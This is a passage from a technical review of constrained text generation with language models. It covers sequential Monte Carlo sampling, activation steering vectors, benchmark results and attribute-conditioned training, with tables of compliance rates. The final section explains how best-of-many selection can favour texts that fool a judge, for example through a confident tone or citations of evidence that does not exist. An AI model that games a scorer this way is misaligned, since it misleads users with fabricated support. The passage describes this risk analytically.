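The quick check must never give zero to a draft that could still pass. "My hobby is" could still continue with "and I enjoy painting", so this draft gets a penalty that is removed once "enjoy" appears. When a draft is complete, the full check replaces the quick one in the draft's weight. The quick check therefore affects which drafts get more computation, but with enough drafts the results still approach the target *π*. The best quick check would be the exact probability that the finished text passes, but this usually can't be computed. For required phrases, *LatticeBridge*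 (2026) approximates it by tracking how much of each phrase the draft already contains.

Given the detailed prompt, Qwen2 0.5B used the requested construction 58% of the time with one draft and 98% with eight. McCurdy and colleagues note that this beats the 96% reported for Llama 3.3 70B, a model 140 times larger. The comparison favors the small model, which wrote single turns rather than a whole conversation. The method greatly helped a very weak model, but Llama 3.1 8B hardly needed it for these constructions.

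It also did better than rejection sampling, which reached 82% with eight tries. Part of that gap probably comes from the scoring, because the rejection baseline counted a text as a failure whenever the checker rejected it, even if the judging model would have accepted it. The two methods scored 58% and 36% even with a single draft, when there was nothing to resample.

On this task, human raters preferred the texts from runs with more drafts. They rated the appropriateness of Qwen2's turns at 2.3 out of 5 with one draft and 3.6 with 16, though they saw only six texts for each setting. Perhaps the turns without the construction were often bad in other ways too.

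Each draft takes computation. Most of the models still wrote more than 100 words per minute with 32 drafts, but Llama 3.1 8B slowed to 60, below the 70 to 90 words per minute at which learners read. Additional constraints also require more drafts. When a second checker limited Qwen2 to about 3,400 word forms that advanced beginners know, its success rate with four drafts fell from 95% to 85%. With eight drafts, the rate rose to 94%.

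### Several constructions, and hundreds of checkers

The same method helped Llama 3.1 8B with Glandorf's harder task, writing a conversational reply that uses up to six requested constructions. The table again lists a separate score for each construction.

| Constructions requested | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One draft | 63.1% | 52.0% | 48.0% | 44.8% | 38.2% |
| Eight drafts | 82.5% | 77.8% | 64.3% | 67.0% | 66.7% |
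| 32 drafts | 86.6% | 86.3% | 74.3% | 75.0% | 68.2% |
| Glandorf's further training and steering | 86.5% | 69.8% | 66.7% | 60.0% | 59.5% |

Generating thirty-two drafts matched Glandorf's method on one construction and beat it on all the combinations, without further training. But getting two thirds of six constructions is still far from enforcement, and the human raters put the figure at 60%. They also saw no improvement in quality here. Some of the published replies are strained, and one contains "I never thought he would get caught, didn't he?"

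Glandorf's method requires a separate trained classifier for each construction. McCurdy and colleagues instead had GPT-5.4 write each checker as a short program and test it by steering Llama, with up to five attempts. They then used a script to correct common coding errors. After poor initial results, they rewrote the checkers for eight of the 29 constructions by hand.

For their largest test, they repeated this for the whole English Grammar Profile, without the rewriting by hand. GPT-5.4 produced usable checkers for 1,218 of 1,222 skills. With 16 drafts, Llama 3.1 8B then produced the target 88.7% of the time at the lowest level and 74.6% at the highest. GPT-5.4 scored above 95% at both levels when asked directly, so it is the better choice where it is available. The checkers are useful when a small model has to run on the learner's own device, but how much they improved Llama's results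 is uncertain because the comparison omits its results without them.

### Matching a whole parse tree

When a text has to match a whole parse tree, *Z* is tiny. *Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference* first prompted GPT-4 with trees that had question marks in place of the words. GPT-4's output matched the whole tree 18% of the time without examples and 20% with five. It often added a word, as in "There is clearly a big problem", where the tree had no place for "big". Even when the prompt included a sentence with the right tree, which GPT-4 could have copied, it succeeded only 32% of the time.

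The study then applied sequential Monte Carlo to smaller models. The quick check was a tagger that predicts each word's place in the tree from the words so far. The main measure was F1, which is 100 when the sentence has the same phrases as the requested tree. GPT-4 scored 47 without examples and 53 with five.

GPT2-large, a model from 2019, scored 12 without steering. Its prompt was empty and didn't include the tree, so this score is closer to a default than to a compliance rate. Steering 20 drafts raised it only to 28. For the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B, whose prompt did include the tree, the same method raised the score from 29 to 58. Copying the best drafts can't help much if none of them is good, and the number of drafts needed to find good ones is proportional to 1/*Z*.

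The software could already recognise the right tree, but it also needed a way to suggest words likely to lead there. Adding a second, very simple model solved the problem. It suggested words that fit the required part of speech, so a slot for a noun mostly received nouns. With the same full check and only six drafts, GPT2-large then reached 94 and Llama 3 8B about 93.

The word suggestions narrowed the vocabulary, so GPT2-large produced repetitive sentences. The method also stops after the number of words in the tree, which left some sentences incomplete. The paper reports that fluency didn't decline, as measured by the probability that the language model assigned to the sentences. However, a model can score well on that measure while writing nearly the same sentence for every tree.

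### Adding a vector to the model's internal state

*Activation steering* changes a model's internal state and doesn't check anything during generation. Each layer updates this state, a long list of numbers for every token, and the state determines which token comes next. Steering adds a fixed list of numbers, the *steering vector*, to it.

Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, obtained their vectors from pairs of prompts. One prompt might be "List some facts about Lionel Messi", and the other the same request with an instruction to use JSON. They recorded the state at the last token of each prompt, subtracted one from the other and averaged the difference over many requests. Scaled to length 1, the average gives a direction *u* that represents the instruction. When the model writes, the software replaces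 the state *h* at one layer with

*h + c·u*

The number *c* sets the strength. For formats, Stolfo and colleagues chose *c* so that the state moved as far in the direction *u* as it normally does when the prompt contains the instruction.

The steering experiments used four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. With no written instruction, about 10% of answers met a format constraint by accident, and steering raised this to about 30%. When the prompt contained the instruction, the models complied 60 to 90% of the time without steering. Adding steering noticeably improved compliance in two of the four models, but the gain was statistically significant only in Phi-3.

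The method is good at moving length in the intended direction. Increasing the strength of a vector for brevity from 0 to 5, 10, 20 and 40 shortened one of Phi-3's film plots from 324 words to 228, 203, 81 and 23. But a user who needs exactly 100 words would have to find the right setting for each request.

Stolfo and colleagues computed a vector from instructions to leave a word out, but adding it made the word more likely. They made the word less likely by computing a vector for including it and subtracting that vector. The increase fits the evidence that a model represents a word when a prompt bans it. However, the vector captures only part of what the instruction does, so the result isn't evidence that written bans make a word more likely.

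Steering lowered the quality of answers about as much as adding a written instruction did, though a few answers became repetitive or nonsensical.

### Which properties a vector can steer

*RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared steering with prompting on five constraints that a program can check. The steered models received only the question, while the prompted models also received the instruction. Besides meeting the constraint, an answer had to be coherent and address the question. The table gives the best result from any steering method, then the result from prompting.

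| Constraint | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only lowercase letters | 89.5% / 97.5% | 82.5% / 90.0% | 89.0% / 88.5% |
| Exactly one sentence | 71.0% / 94.0% | 29.0% / 93.0% | 13.0% / 86.0% |
| No commas | 31.0% / 95.0% | 33.0% / 91.0% | 63.5% / 92.5% |
| End with a question | 15.5% / 94.0% | 3.5% / 89.0% | 6.0% / 89.0% |
| End with "Hope this helps!" | 0% / 97.5% | 0% / 91.5% | 0% / 93.5% |

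Averaged over the five constraints, the best single steering method scored 28 to 39%, depending on the model, and prompting scored 90 to 96%. The steering scores are slightly inflated, because Cai and colleagues chose the layer and strength for each constraint on the same 200 questions they used to report the scores. Steering didn't help Qwen3-8B end its responses with a question, which it did 16% of the time without steering.

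Stolfo and colleagues also found that steering did poorly on required endings. They suggested that averaging blurred the ending because it differed from prompt to prompt. That can't be the whole explanation, since "Hope this helps!" never varied and still never appeared in an answer that passed. A more likely reason is that the vector pushes in the same direction at every token. This suits a requirement like lowercase letters, which applies throughout the text, but it doesn't indicate when to write a closing sentence that should appear only once.

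The instruction was also present in the model's internal state. In Qwen3-8B, 650 of 1,152 attention heads (small components that pass information between tokens) allowed a simple classifier to tell perfectly whether the prompt asked for the fixed ending. Changing the output of 48 such heads still never produced the ending. Ordinary software can add "Hope this helps!" after the model has finished, so steering isn't needed for this task.

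Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, made the same kind of comparison for style. They computed steering vectors for 36 traits in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each vector, they looked for the strength that expressed the trait most while keeping the text coherent, since steering too strongly produces gibberish. Bullet points, step-by-step structure, a formal tone, an informal tone, rhetorical questions and capitals for emphasis were among the ten traits that steering worked best for in both models. Rhyme, screenplay form, question-and-answer form, tweets, conditional sentences and the third person were among the ten it worked worst for.

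Subbiah and colleagues conclude that steering vectors work best for traits that affect the whole text and resemble a chat model's usual style. Rhyme fits this conclusion, since it matters only at the ends of lines and steers badly. Rhetorical questions don't fit, because they are local but steer well, and neither does screenplay form, which shapes the whole text but steers badly. Familiarity is a better guide, though conditional sentences and the third person are familiar and still steer badly.

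Vectors also interfere with one another. When Subbiah and colleagues applied two at once, the traits were expressed 16 to 40 points more weakly on a 100-point scale, depending on the method and model. With four, most methods produced the traits weakly or not at all. Stolfo and colleagues had more success combining a format with a length limit, perhaps because those two constraints are largely unrelated. Some vectors also worked in answers to general questions but not in emails or summaries. The vector for headings, for example, lost much of its effect in both models.

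### Training on measured attributes

A developer who needs the same kind of control many times can train it into the model. In *LingGen*, Elgaar and Amiri (2024) did this for 40 attributes, including the number of words, clauses and proper nouns, the share of words that are not repeated, and the age at which people typically learn the words. They used programs to measure all 40 in 6.8 million short texts, then trained OPT-350M, a small model, to reproduce each text from its measurements. This needs no human labels, because every text matches its own measurements.

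A small network turns the requested attribute values into a vector, which the model adds to its representation of the token that marks the start of the text. Elgaar and Amiri hid a varying share of the attributes during training so that a user can specify any number of them.

The reported error is the squared difference between requested and actual values, after rescaling each attribute to a standard deviation of 1. It was 2.00 for OPT-350M without control, 1.08 for LingGen and 3.11 for Llama 3.1 70B, which received the requested values in a prompt. Two texts drawn at random from the same collection would have an average squared difference of 2, so the uncontrolled model scored as expected for a model with no information about the request. A text with the average value for every attribute would score about 1, so LingGen's average error looks unimpressive.

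That average hides large differences between attributes, and on some of them the control is real:

| Average error | OPT-350M, no control | Llama 3.1 70B, prompted | LingGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total words | 14.1 | 10.4 | 1.8 |
| Content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives, adverbs) | 6.9 | 6.0 | 1.5 |
| Uncommon words | 3.6 | 4.3 | 1.3 |

LingGen's texts were within two words of the requested length on average, though none was longer than 100 tokens. Llama, which is about 200 times larger, did little better than a model that ignored the request. Some of Llama's difficulty probably comes from its prompt, which was full of unfamiliar labels and numbers.

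Some attributes conflict regardless of the control method. Asking for a high share of unrepeated words made LingGen worse at matching the requested total length and reading level, since long texts have to repeat words like "the". Specifying the number of sentences helped it match the requested average sentence length but made the number of dependent clauses harder to control.

LingGen is faster than steering during generation. After 18 hours of training on one graphics processor, it writes as fast as the original model, while the slowest competing method took 237 times as long per token. However, its list of attributes is fixed, and adding a new one requires more training and a program that measures it. The model also received no topic in these tests, so it could write four sentences as requested, but their subject was arbitrary. In one case, they were about the release of a new version of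 "Sonic".

### When the checker accepts the wrong text

One of the LingGen tests required text with no uncommon or repeated words. Llama answered "cat the dog", which passes both checks. The target *π* should make such answers rare because it keeps the model's tendency to produce sensible text, but it can't exclude them. A prompt that lists only numerical targets makes them more likely.

McCurdy and colleagues had a similar problem with their judge. A small Llama model was supposed to use "enjoy" with a verb in *-ing*. It wrote that it would respond with the next part of the question in "enjoying" + "ing". GPT-5-nano counted this as correct, but Claude Haiku 4.5 did not.

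A judge's false acceptances matter more when the property is rare. Suppose a judge accepts every text that has the property and 5% of those that don't. If the model produces the property 58% of the time, then out of 10,000 texts the judge correctly accepts 5,800 and wrongly accepts 210, so 3.5% of the accepted texts lack the property. If the model produces it 1% of the time, the judge correctly accepts 100 and wrongly accepts 495, so 83% of the accepted texts lack it. Users most need enforcement for rare properties, and enforcing those takes a far more accurate judge.

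No one can write such a checker for irony or persuasiveness. A language model can act as the judge instead, and the mathematics allows *φ* to be its verdict. But judges of style disagree even about formality, and the model can only estimate whether a text would change readers' minds. Generating more texts and keeping the one with the highest score doesn't solve this. The winner among four candidates is probably one of the better texts, but the winner among 4,000 may well score highest because the judge wrongly rewards, for instance, a confident tone or citations of evidence that doesn't exist.
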